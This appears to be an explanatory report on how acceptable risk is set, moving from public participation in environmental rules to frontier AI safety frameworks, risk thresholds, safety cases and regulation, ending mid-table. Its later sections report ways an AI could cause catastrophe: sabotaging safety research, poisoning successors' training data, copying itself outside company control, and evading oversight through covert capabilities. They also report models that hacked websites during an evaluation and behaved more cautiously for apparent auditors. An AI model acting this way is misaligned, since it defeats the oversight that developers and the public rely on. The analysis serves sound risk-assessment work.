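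One disagreement arose because members meant different things by "granular activated carbon," a filtering technology, and had different ideas of what it could do. An adviser explained that there were two main types of system, and the working group later defined each.

Members also had to interpret the numbers. Requiring every supplier to remove 99.99 per cent of viruses does not protect all towns equally, because it leaves one virus in every 10,000. If one town's source contains 1,000 times as many viruses as another's, its tap water will too. The committee wanted every community to have the same protection, so it asked how much source water varied.

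These gaps in the data led to the provisional limits and the data-collection rule described earlier, and to a third rule on treating surface water. Members who favoured stricter limits insisted on including draft limits for the second round of talks. They set these low so that everyone would have a reason to come back.

The committee had planned six meetings and needed eight. The National Academies report that almost all the parties accepted the process, but the representative of small, mostly rural suppliers left and appealed to Congress. The Senate then amended a bill in the small suppliers' favour, though the bill failed for unrelated reasons. The National Academies' *Implementing the New Approach* suggests that governments consider declaring in advance that the results of some deliberations will bind the agency. That would not have helped here, because a promise by the EPA does not bind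 Congress. The people who drink the water took part only through organisations that represented them.

### Changing the weights and ending the discussion

Deliberation can also change the numbers in a formula. In the late 1980s the Florida Power Corporation asked two groups to choose criteria for siting a coal-fired power station and to divide about 100 points among those criteria. One group consisted of company staff, and the other of eight prominent people, including environmentalists, officials and business representatives.

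The staff at first gave 54 points to avoiding damage to wetlands, while the outside group gave it 15. The outside group also added a criterion, worth 19 points, that favoured land near areas people had already disturbed. After reading the outside group's reasons, the staff cut the weight for wetlands to 14 and gave the new criterion 11. The total difference between the two groups' weights, across all nine criteria, fell from 101 points to 34. Consultants then scored 172 areas with each set of weights. Of the 61 areas on at least one group's shortlist, 55 were on both.

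The company eventually chose a site that both groups recommended, and licensing went ahead without opposition. But the agreement does not show that the final weights were right, and the advisers were public figures rather than people who would live near the station.

Renn and colleagues developed a model that divides the work of deliberation among different groups. Organisers in Western Europe have used it to choose sites for waste facilities. Interest groups name the options and harms to study, and the staff include every harm that anyone names. Experts then estimate the effects of each option and record their disagreements on video. Finally, a panel of citizens, often chosen at random, watches the videos, questions the experts and recommends a decision. Leaving estimates to experts and criteria to citizens can mean that some harms are missed, and the model partly solves this problem by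 letting interest groups add them before the experts begin.

The National Academies advise participants to agree beforehand on how their discussion will end. They can decide by majority vote, give each participant a veto, or use a "half veto", which lets any two participants together block a decision. If each of 18 participants independently has a 95 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, the proposal has about a 40 per cent chance of passing if each can veto it and a 77 per cent chance under the half veto. A majority vote would almost certainly pass it, even if it placed an intolerable burden on one participant.

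### Does participation lead to better decisions?

*The Effects of Public Participation*, part of a 2008 National Academies review, examined studies of environmental decisions. On average, processes with more participation did better on the quality of the decision, its legitimacy in the eyes of those involved, and the participants' capacity to take part in later decisions. But the review also concluded that participation can produce worse results than a less participatory process would have.

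The largest study they discuss, by Beierle and Cayford, covered 239 cases. Fewer than a quarter of the processes based on public meetings and hearings earned a high rating for success, compared with over 90 per cent of negotiations and mediations. Beierle and Cayford warned that some of the more intensive processes reached agreement by leaving out participants or ignoring issues, so they may have looked more successful to those who took part than to anyone outside.

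Groups with more time and expert support also did better. Bradbury compared citizens' advisory boards at eight sites where the US Department of Energy was cleaning up hazardous materials, mostly from making nuclear weapons. The two boards that met for two days every other month and had their own technical committees did best on every measure. Four boards with similar committees met for only three or four hours a month and scored slightly above the middle. The two boards with neither the time nor the committees scored at or near the bottom.

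The evidence on how many groups to include is less clear. Leach reviewed 25 studies of participation in the work of the US Forest Service. Ten found that broad participation contributed to success, but six found that it detracted from success. Twelve found that a comprehensive and sustained process helped, and none found that it detracted.

Most of this research relies on participants' opinions. In a study by Langbein, 152 people rated 14 EPA rules, eight developed through negotiation and six through the usual procedure. The negotiated rules received higher ratings on 13 of 15 measures, including the quality of the science and how likely they seemed to survive a legal challenge, but they led to lawsuits just as often as the others. This is evidence against the hope that people who help make a decision will be less likely to sue. It also shows how participants' satisfaction with a process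 can affect their judgement of its results.

Another weakness is that agencies do not choose at random which decisions to negotiate. Before the drinking-water talks, the EPA checked that there were fairly few competing interests and that the parties wanted to settle the matter in good faith. Rules that pass such a test might have turned out well under any procedure. Selection can also make participation look less effective than it is. Participants in 20 American estuaries with a federal programme of participatory planning reported more trust and agreement than people in ten estuaries without it, but they did worse on a measure of actual cooperation. This may be because the estuaries in the programme had harder problems to begin with.

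Experiments avoid this difficulty, but there are few of them. Arvai told 378 people about NASA's decision to use a nuclear generator in space. Some learnt that experts had made the decision, and others that the public had also taken part. The second group supported the decision more, although both groups ranked the risks similarly. None of them had taken part themselves, so believing that other citizens had was enough to increase support. An agency could therefore gain support from a consultation that had no effect on its decision.

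Fishkin and colleagues have run deliberative polls on many subjects. In these polls, a random sample of people receive balanced information, talk in small groups and question experts. Participants learnt about the issue and often changed their minds, and those who learnt most changed most. Their views were as likely to move further apart as closer together, so deliberation did not reliably produce consensus or extremism. In another experiment, people who discussed a payment to offset carbon emissions considered more factors and relied less on their existing attitudes, but the average amount they were willing to pay did not change.

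The National Academies acknowledge that researchers who favour participation may be more likely to study it and to criticise negative findings. There is fairly good evidence that participants learn and come away more satisfied, but much less on whether participation led to cleaner water or fewer people being harmed.

### Asking people about AI

The Collective Intelligence Project's *Participatory AI Risk Prioritization* (2023) describes an early attempt to involve the public in decisions about AI. Over two weeks in June 2023, a representative sample of 1,000 Americans saw pairs of statements about what to ensure when making AI safe for the public. They chose the statement they preferred from each pair and could add their own. The final list had 136 statements, 92 from the organisers and 44 from participants.

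Participants wrote all five of the top-ranked statements. The highest-ranked statement was that people should understand AI fully, because relying too much on something they did not understand was "a huge concern". The lowest-ranked was a proposal to get rid of regulations and let AI "run wild". When the organisers grouped the statements, those about oversight, understanding and governance ranked above every category of specific risk.

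The organisers removed statements they could not act on, such as one that humankind should not be "dabbling in AI" at all, so participants could not vote against building the technology. Only six of them later discussed their concerns with OpenAI, so for most people the exercise was closer to a survey than to deliberation. OpenAI had agreed in advance to consider and respond to the results. It accepted that researchers should evaluate overreliance more thoroughly and described several programmes for outside input, but it named no decision that the results had changed.

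*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel 2026) summarises a more recent study, in which 272 AI experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The organisers first defined a catastrophic financial loss as at least $10 billion, but raised the threshold to $100 billion after a pilot test, partly because estimates of existing damage already exceeded the lower figure. The paper acknowledges that this left a gap between "severe" losses, which ended at $10 billion, and catastrophic ones. The ratings can help a government decide which risk to tackle first, but not how much of any risk to allow.

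Before a public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power was about 50 per cent. This was ten times the median answer to a similar question in the 2023 survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) attributes the difference partly to the audience having chosen to attend, and also to changes in the question's wording and in AI. An open meeting about an AI risk threshold could attract a similarly unusual group, which is one reason to choose participants at random.

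| Exercise | Participants | What they judged | Limit on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective Intelligence Project, 2023 | 1,000 Americans | Which concerns matter most | None |
| Expert study, 2025 | 272 AI experts | Probability and severity of 24 risks | None |
| Harvard event, 2026 | People who chose to attend | Probability of catastrophe | None |
| Legal AI survey, 2026 | Members of the public | Whether to accept AI for certain legal tasks | Acceptance of one scenario, not a numerical limit |
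| Australian survey, 2025 | 933 Australians | Safety standards, and risks weighed against benefits and delay | Several, which do not agree |

The legal survey shows how acceptance of risk can depend on the use. In *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026), respondents read about a possible future use of AI in legal disputes and rated its risks as medium in severity but likely to affect many people. They then said whether they would accept the risks for two types of legal task and explained the trade-offs behind their answers. A regulator could learn from these answers which uses people object to and why.

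The Australian survey came closest to asking for a general limit. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, reports three results that bear on it:

- 94 per cent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, in which the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight.
- Half would not accept a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, even in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.
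- 80 per cent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 0.5 per cent.

These answers are hard to turn into one acceptance criterion. Someone who takes 500 flights in a lifetime runs a total risk of about 1 in 60,000, and a 1 per cent risk is 600 times greater. If the half of respondents who did not refuse the 1 per cent risk would accept it, at least 44 per cent of all respondents both wanted airline standards and would take a 1 per cent risk. Their answers may still be consistent, because the 1 per cent risk in the question came with enormous benefits.

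Support for delay does not set a limit either, because respondents could prefer a 0.5 per cent risk to a 5 per cent one and still think 0.5 per cent far too high. But the delay would reduce the risk by 4.5 percentage points, so anyone who supports it because it lowers the expected loss must think a catastrophe at least as bad as 222 years of delay (10 years ÷ 0.045).

Noetel, who worked on the survey, uses it to argue for AI-specific regulation. For his headline figure, he compares aviation's 150 or so deaths a year with an AI risk "at least 4,000 times higher", which would be about 600,000 deaths a year. That converts a small chance of an enormous disaster into a steady annual loss. AI also has no obvious equivalent to the flight as a unit for measuring risk.

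Developers may not ask the public for a limit. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), reviewers gave one company a score of zero for consultation because they found no evidence that it had asked the public which levels of risk were acceptable or sought guidance on this from regulators.

Some people want to give citizens a much larger role. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a citizens' assembly that would represent the diversity of humanity and be independent of AI companies and national governments. They argue that rival companies and countries would slow down if each could trust the others to do the same. That trust would require inspections and a witness that all sides believed. Evaluators who work for the companies and apply the companies' own thresholds could not fill that role. An assembly without legal powers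 would still depend on governments and companies to act on its advice. On a smaller scale, Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation in international AI governance, was helping to design community assemblies in September 2026.

### When the votes don't add up

An assembly that sets a limit has to combine its members' answers, which can be difficult even if every member is well informed and consistent. For example, suppose Clara, Dan and Ella must decide whether an AI system is acceptable, and they agree that it is unacceptable only if misuse is feasible and the safeguards would fail.

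| | Is misuse feasible? | Would the safeguards fail? | Is the system unacceptable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dan | Yes | No | No |
| Ella | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the panel think misuse is feasible, and most think the safeguards would fail. Under the panel's own rule, these two majority views make the system unacceptable, yet two of the three members find it acceptable. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. It can be more common in larger panels. If every member tossed one coin to answer the misuse question and another to answer the safeguards question, the conflict would arise in about 9 per cent of three-person panels and nearly 25 per cent of very large ones.

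The panel could vote only on the last question and approve the system. This follows most members' view of the system, but it leaves the panel without a consistent set of majority views to give as its reasons. A developer who asked whether to improve the safeguards would learn that most members expected them to fail, even though the panel had approved the system. The drinking-water committee did something similar when it agreed on rules without agreeing on how to define the problem. This worked because the committee needed a proposal more than a shared explanation.

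Alternatively, the panel could vote on the first two questions and apply the rule to the results. It would then find the system unacceptable for clear reasons, but it would overrule two of its three members. The procedure also rewards dishonesty. If Dan wants the system approved, he can change the verdict by saying that misuse is not feasible, although he believes it is. The person who writes the questions can also influence the verdict. If the chair asked only whether misuse would succeed despite the safeguards, two members would say no.

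A third possibility is to require more than two-thirds of the panel to support any answer. If more than two-thirds say yes to each of the first two questions, fewer than a third reject each one. Fewer than two-thirds can then reject at least one and find the system acceptable, so the panel can never contradict itself in the way it did above. But it may be unable to reach an answer. On a panel of three, more than two-thirds means everyone, and Clara, Dan and Ella do not all agree on any question, so the outcome is whatever happens by default, either release or refusal.

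The panel could also leave one question to a specialist. If Clara is an expert on misuse, the panel might accept her answer on whether misuse is feasible, while all three members vote on the safeguards. The panel would then judge the system unacceptable. This makes sense if the question is purely technical and Clara is reliable, but the members no longer have an equal say.

The difficulty remains when members give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers. If each yes in the table means 90 per cent and each no means 10 per cent, and the two answers are independent, averaging the members' answers to each question gives 63 per cent for both. Multiplying these averages gives a 40 per cent chance that misuse is feasible and the safeguards fail. If each member instead multiplies their own two probabilities first, the results are 81, 9 and 9 per cent, which average 33 per cent. A panel with a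 limit of 35 per cent would reject the system by the first method and approve it by the second.

In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that any voting procedure will sometimes give contradictory or incomplete answers if it allows members to hold any consistent views, counts them equally and treats every question in the same way. Further discussion may help, since Clara might persuade Dan that the safeguards are weak, but discussion does not always lead to agreement, and a tired member may give in without being convinced. A panel should choose its voting procedure before anyone knows how the others will answer, because someone who knows the answers could choose the procedure that gives the verdict they want.

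## How do AI developers and governments decide which risks are acceptable?

The companies that build frontier AI models make most of these decisions, under rules they have largely written themselves. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" without adequate safeguards. They could define these thresholds by estimated risk, by model capability, or in other ways. A month later, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung observed in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that companies were increasingly defining thresholds by capability, and that it was unclear whether this kept the risk acceptable.

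### How a capability threshold works

When developers set a *capability threshold*, they promise that if tests show a model can do a certain dangerous thing, they will add safeguards before going further.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model under development reaches "Critical" capability, OpenAI must have safeguards in place during development too, even if it never plans to release the model. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, staff write one report on whether the model has crossed a threshold and another on whether the safeguards work. A group of senior staff reads both, assesses the remaining risk, and advises whether the model is safe enough to deploy. OpenAI's leadership can accept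 or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decision.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version) calls its thresholds "critical capability levels". The company runs tests meant to give warning before a model reaches one, and then draws up a response. An internal governance body must judge that the safeguards reduce the risk enough before a model that has reached a level can be generally released.

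Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz says the new version's basic principle is flexibility. The company still has thresholds, for example for models that automate AI research or help make chemical and biological weapons, but it relies more on periodic reports in which it argues that the risk is low. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had abandoned its unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company needed the flexibility.

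| Company | What triggers action | What must follow | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" or "Critical" capability | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal group |
| Google DeepMind | Tests suggest that a model is near a critical capability level | A response plan, and a case for the safeguards before general release | An internal governance body |
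| Anthropic | Thresholds for automated AI research and for chemical and biological weapons | Safeguards, and an argument that the risk is low | Anthropic; a trust that helps to govern it may request outside review |

AI developers apply a capability threshold before estimating harm, whereas an English housing inspector estimates harm first and then compares the score with the 1,000-point line. When a model crosses the capability threshold, the company must judge whether the risk is acceptable, and the answer depends on what it means by "sufficiently" or "enough". Two developers could therefore adopt the same thresholds, run the same tests, and still release models with very different residual risks.

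It is easier for tests to show that a model can do something than that it can't. In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI agents, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that no public model METR had previously tried could solve, and METR did not have enough hard tasks to put an upper limit on its capabilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. A developer whose threshold lies beyond the hardest available test likewise has to infer that its model falls short of the threshold.

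A model can also cross a threshold while posing little risk of catastrophe. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This is not necessarily a fault, since an early warning is useful only if it comes before disaster is near.

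Companies may be tempted, however, to move a threshold that has become inconvenient. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to two thresholds since the previous report. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds the new wording on automated research harder to parse but acceptable. He worries more about the new threshold for novel biological weapons, which now considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts. He expects any leading developer whose model crossed a threshold in an apparently harmless way to rewrite the threshold or find a reason to ignore it. He also expects developers to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if it technically hasn't. If he is right on both counts, companies will in practice rely on their judgement at the time, and will lose the advantage of fixing a criterion before seeing the risk estimate.

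### From a limit on risk to a limit on capability

A *risk threshold* is a limit set directly on the probability and severity of harm, similar to those that aviation and nuclear regulators use. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that a model must not add more than a certain number of percentage points to the chance of cybercriminals causing a certain amount of damage. They consider such limits more principled than capability thresholds because people ultimately care about harm. They also expect a stated limit to discourage motivated reasoning.

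Their main objection is that nobody can yet estimate the risks of AI reliably. A strict limit would also give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. They say a company should first decide how much risk is too much, then work out which capabilities would push the risk above that limit and which safeguards would bring it back down. The company should then base its decisions mainly on the resulting capability thresholds.

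A simplified example shows how the derivation might go. Suppose society will accept an extra yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of a biological attack that kills thousands. Let *n* be the number of groups that attempt one each year, *d* the amount by which the model raises each group's chance of success, and *s* the share of attempts in which safeguards block the model's help. For small probabilities,

Extra yearly risk ≈ *n* × *d* × (1 − *s*)

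If ten groups try each year and a model with expert knowledge raises each one's chance of success by one percentage point, the extra risk without safeguards is 10 × 0.01, or 1 in 10. Safeguards that work 90 per cent of the time reduce it to 1 in 100, still ten times the limit of 1 in 1,000, so they have to work 99 per cent of the time. A model that raised each group's chance by only a hundredth of a percentage point would meet the limit without safeguards, so the capability threshold belongs where the increase exceeds that amount.

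Nobody can measure a change of a hundredth of a percentage point in the success rate of terrorist attacks, so the company has to translate that figure into something testable, such as whether beginners can complete a difficult laboratory procedure with the model's help. Each step in the translation adds uncertainty. If the company assumes that ten groups would try an attack but 100 would, the safeguards have to work 99.9 per cent of the time, and no test of the model could reveal the mistaken assumption.

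Koessler and colleagues accept this, and say that a risk threshold should inform the choice of capability threshold but not determine it. The calculation is still useful, because an outsider who thinks the safeguards are too weak can ask the company which figures it disputes. The outsider can't do this with a threshold such as "High capability", which has no figures to recalculate.

Koessler and colleagues also discuss a much cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can calculate this figure early, but it is a poor guide to what the model will do. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look.

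Someone still has to choose the limit of 1 in 1,000. Koessler and colleagues list the trade-offs: how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to treat uncertainty about all of these. They encourage companies to experiment with risk thresholds but think regulators have the most legitimacy to define them. They add that the form of a limit can reflect ideas of fairness. For example, American oil and gas facilities must meet stricter limits for people in schools, hospitals and prisons.

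Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often departed from established risk management and might even undermine it. They distinguish problems caused by expert disagreement from problems of poor implementation, where people know what to do but don't do it. One gap comes at the start of the process, where standards call for organisations to consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. Most developers do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. This is also unusually hard for frontier AI, because what a model can do depends on the instructions, tools and other software that users combine with it. In the example, a company's model would pass if the company never thought of biological attacks, because it would have no *n*, *d* or *s* to estimate.

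### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

The example used marginal risk, which is the risk that a model adds to a baseline. The baseline might be a world that has textbooks and search engines but no AI, the developer's own previous model, or the models its competitors already offer.

Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe is 2 per cent before a company releases its first model, and each new model adds one percentage point. The company's rule is that a model may add no more than 1.5 points to the risk from its predecessor.

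| Release | Total yearly risk | Added to predecessor's risk | Added to the original 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1 point | 1 point |
| 2 | 4% | 1 point | 2 points |
| 4 | 6% | 1 point | 4 points |
| 7 | 9% | 1 point | 7 points |
| 10 | 12% | 1 point | 10 points |

Every release passes, and the company can truthfully call each increase small, but the yearly risk has grown sixfold, from 2 to 12 per cent. With one release a year, and treating each year's chance as independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe over the ten years is about 54 per cent, compared with about 18 per cent if the yearly risk had stayed at 2 per cent. A rule that limited the total yearly risk to 5 per cent would have stopped the fourth release.

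Competitors can push the baseline up in the same way. If one company releases a model that brings the risk to 3 per cent, a second can release one that raises it to 4 per cent, and the first can then raise it to 5. Neither exceeds its own limit on how much risk a release may add, and each can blame the other for the total.

Every company's marginal risk can be zero even when the total is large. Suppose two developers offer equally dangerous models and an attacker needs only one. The chance of an attack is 10 per cent if either or both models are on the market, and 2 per cent if neither is. Each company can correctly say that withdrawing its model alone would change nothing, although the two models together raise the chance of an attack by eight percentage points.

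A company can reason this way in good faith. If its decision would not change the danger, withholding the model deprives users of its benefits and protects nobody. Fischhoff and colleagues argue that people accept options, not risks, which supports comparing a release with what would happen otherwise. For a single developer, that comparison shows the marginal risk, meaning how much danger its own release adds. But a government can restrict both models at once, so it needs to know the total risk.

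The same reasoning can weaken a company's safeguards. When OpenAI updated its framework in 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It attached conditions, including a public announcement and an assessment that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions partly guard against the ratchet in the example, but OpenAI itself judges whether it has met them.

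Mowshowitz praises Anthropic's August report for covering both the total risk and the risk Anthropic adds given that other developers exist. A company could go further by fixing its baseline at a certain date, or by limiting both each increase in risk and the total. Under either rule, the assessment of the tenth model in the table would also count the risk added by the previous nine.

### Anthropic's "low" risk and METR's review

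Anthropic's August report covered the models it had on 15 July 2026, including Mythos 5 and a more capable system it called "Model 2". *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company did not plan to release Model 2. Part of Anthropic's report concerned *misalignment*, which roughly means that something in a model's processing pushes it towards behaviour that a well-informed, reasonable person would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable. Anthropic considered eight ways this could lead to catastrophe. For instance, a model might sabotage safety research, plant flaws in its successors' training data, or copy itself to computers outside the company's control.

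Anthropic divided the risk into three parts: misalignment it already knew about, unknown misalignment that would show up in a wide range of situations, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular contexts. For each part,

Risk = probability that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

As Mowshowitz points out, this is true by definition, so the argument depends on whether anyone can estimate the terms. Anthropic mostly estimated them in words. It called the expected harm from known misalignment "low" and said that severe, widespread misalignment it didn't know about was "very unlikely". It thought its safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment did exist.

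Much of this depends on Anthropic's claim that its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to get around the oversight that would otherwise reveal misbehaviour. Anthropic acknowledged that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Some invented figures show why. Suppose that, before any tests, the chance of severe misalignment is 10 per cent, and that an aligned model always passes. If the tests catch 95 per cent of misaligned models, a clean result lowers the chance to

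(0.10 × 0.05) ÷ (0.10 × 0.05 + 0.90) ≈ 0.6 per cent

If misaligned models can hide and the tests catch only 20 per cent of them, the same clean result is weaker evidence and leaves about an 8 per cent chance that the model is misaligned.

Anthropic concluded that its claims supported a risk rating of "very low", the same as in its previous report, but it chose "low" because its uncertainty had grown. Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents to explain the change.

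*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, gives METR's assessment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

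Two people can agree on the risk from today's model but disagree sharply about the next one if they have different reasons for their estimates. A catastrophe might require, for instance, that a model is misaligned, that it can do the damage, and that the safeguards fail.

| | Misaligned | Capable | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, today's model | 1% | 50% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Reviewer, today's model | 20% | 1% | 25% | 0.05% |
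| Company, next model | 1% | 50% | 10% | 0.05% |
| Reviewer, next model | 20% | 50% | 25% | 2.5% |

The figures are again invented, and Anthropic did not claim that its models were as capable as this company's. But METR's reasoning implies that, in this example, the reviewer's estimate rises fiftyfold when the next model becomes capable enough, even though nothing else has changed. Someone who trusts the training and the safeguards can rely on the old verdict for longer than someone who trusts mainly in the model's limits, who needs a new assessment whenever those limits change. METR's review appeared 97 days after the date that the report covered.

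Multiplying the three probabilities also hides a problem that Mowshowitz raises about Anthropic's safeguards. If the tests have missed a model that is misaligned in a wide range of situations, the company should be less confident that its monitoring will catch that model's harmful actions. Safeguards that stop 90 per cent of bad behaviour in general might stop a much smaller share of it from models that the tests missed.

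The evidence about monitoring was mixed. Jurkovic and colleagues read Anthropic's internal version of the report and thought, because of examples Anthropic had withheld from the public, that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. Mowshowitz mentions an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the open internet in 141,006 runs and hacked real websites on three occasions. He says Anthropic noticed only when it reviewed its records after similar events at OpenAI.

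METR's review has limits too. Jurkovic and colleagues describe it as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's report, so they could not check the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage, but it removed nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had much more access for its November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but the public learned less of what METR saw. The evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This concern is reasonable for safety as well as for profit, but removing the evidence means that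 readers have to trust METR's judgement where they might otherwise have tested it.

Outside reviewers can improve a company's argument even if they cannot stop a release. METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's February 2026 report and an updated version that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public text. But METR assessed only the size of the risk, and Anthropic decided whether to accept it.

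### Safety cases

METR objected more to the argument than to the conclusion. A safety case, which British nuclear operators have long had to submit, is supposed to expose weaknesses in an argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes a safety case, which is an argument about one system, from the companies' frameworks, which are policies for a whole organisation. Writing the argument out can help developers and outsiders find its flaws, and a regulator could use it to check whether a company has followed the more subjective parts of its own framework.

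A developer might claim that its model is safe enough to release publicly because criminals cannot use it to build a biological weapon. To support this, the developer would argue that the model refuses dangerous requests, that attempts to trick it into complying fail, and that monitoring catches any misuse that gets through. Each claim needs evidence, and a critic can challenge any of them. For instance, if testers spent only a week trying to trick the model, their failure is weak evidence that others would fail too.

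*Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) distinguishes several types of argument that a developer could make for a system's safety. The developer can argue that the system is incapable of causing a catastrophe, that its safeguards would prevent one, or that it can be trusted not to cause one even though it could. METR accepted mainly the first type, which gets weaker as models improve.

OpenAI adopted safety cases in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). It now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. The earlier review matters because a model can do harm before it is released. In September, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

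A safety case depends on evidence that may not exist. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that people are talking about auditing safety claims before companies have made any that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control, and good results on alignment tests may only show that training has taught a model to do well on them. A safety case also needs a definition of "acceptably safe", and if the developer supplies it, even a flawless argument can prove less than the public would want.

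### What the law requires

A law can set a limit on acceptable risk, require developers to set one, or leave the question open. The EU's AI Act mostly leaves it open. Providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to select job applicants, must reduce risks until the residual risk of each hazard, and of the system as a whole, "is judged to be acceptable". The sentence does not specify who makes this judgment or by what standard. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), the EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

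Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, criticised the European Commission's draft, which required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible" in view of the state of the art. They argued that this rule was unworkable if read narrowly. If each extra month of testing halves the remaining risk, another month would always reduce it further, so the provider could never stop. They preferred amendments from the European Parliament that would have required risk reduction to be reasonable and its costs to be compared with its benefits. They also argued that such judgements need public legitimacy, through guidance from regulators and a real say for the people affected. The final Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", but still does not specify when further reduction stops being worthwhile.

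Developers of the largest general-purpose models have separate duties, and they can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. The code comes closer to a real acceptance criterion. A company that signs it must define measurable tiers for each systemic risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and explain how it uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests and for later changes. The company itself proposes the limit beyond which a risk is unacceptable, as well as the margin. For example, if a company considers a model unacceptable at a score of 60 on a test of hacking skill, and experience suggests that users will find ways to raise the score by ten points after release, the company should act at a score of 50.

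Several American states also require developers to disclose their own rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of contributing materially to a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. This definition is only part of a risk threshold, because it specifies a severity but no maximum probability. Large developers must publish how they set and apply thresholds for such risks. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), New York will require published safety frameworks from January 2027. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the first state law to add annual independent audits, which will start in 2028.

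Companies have responded with separate documents for regulators. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic ones. It applies to OpenAI's released models and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around oversight. OpenAI says its older framework remains the foundation and goes beyond what the law requires. Calvin complains that Anthropic's equivalent document contains no binding rules on models used internally. Because the states require companies to follow what they publish, companies have some reason to promise less.

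The federal government so far has only a voluntary agreement with AI companies, the White House accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have them. Such standards could require a company to follow its own procedures without limiting how much risk those procedures may allow.

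The auditors will also have few established methods to use. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that no standard exists for a rigorous audit of a frontier model. Critics told Krywko that auditors who work alongside a company's staff may become too friendly to criticise them. Researchers at the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. The models were slightly more cautious with people they took for employees of AI companies, so an auditor might see better behaviour than the public does.

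| Law or agreement | Position in December 2026 | Who states the limit? |
|---|---|---|
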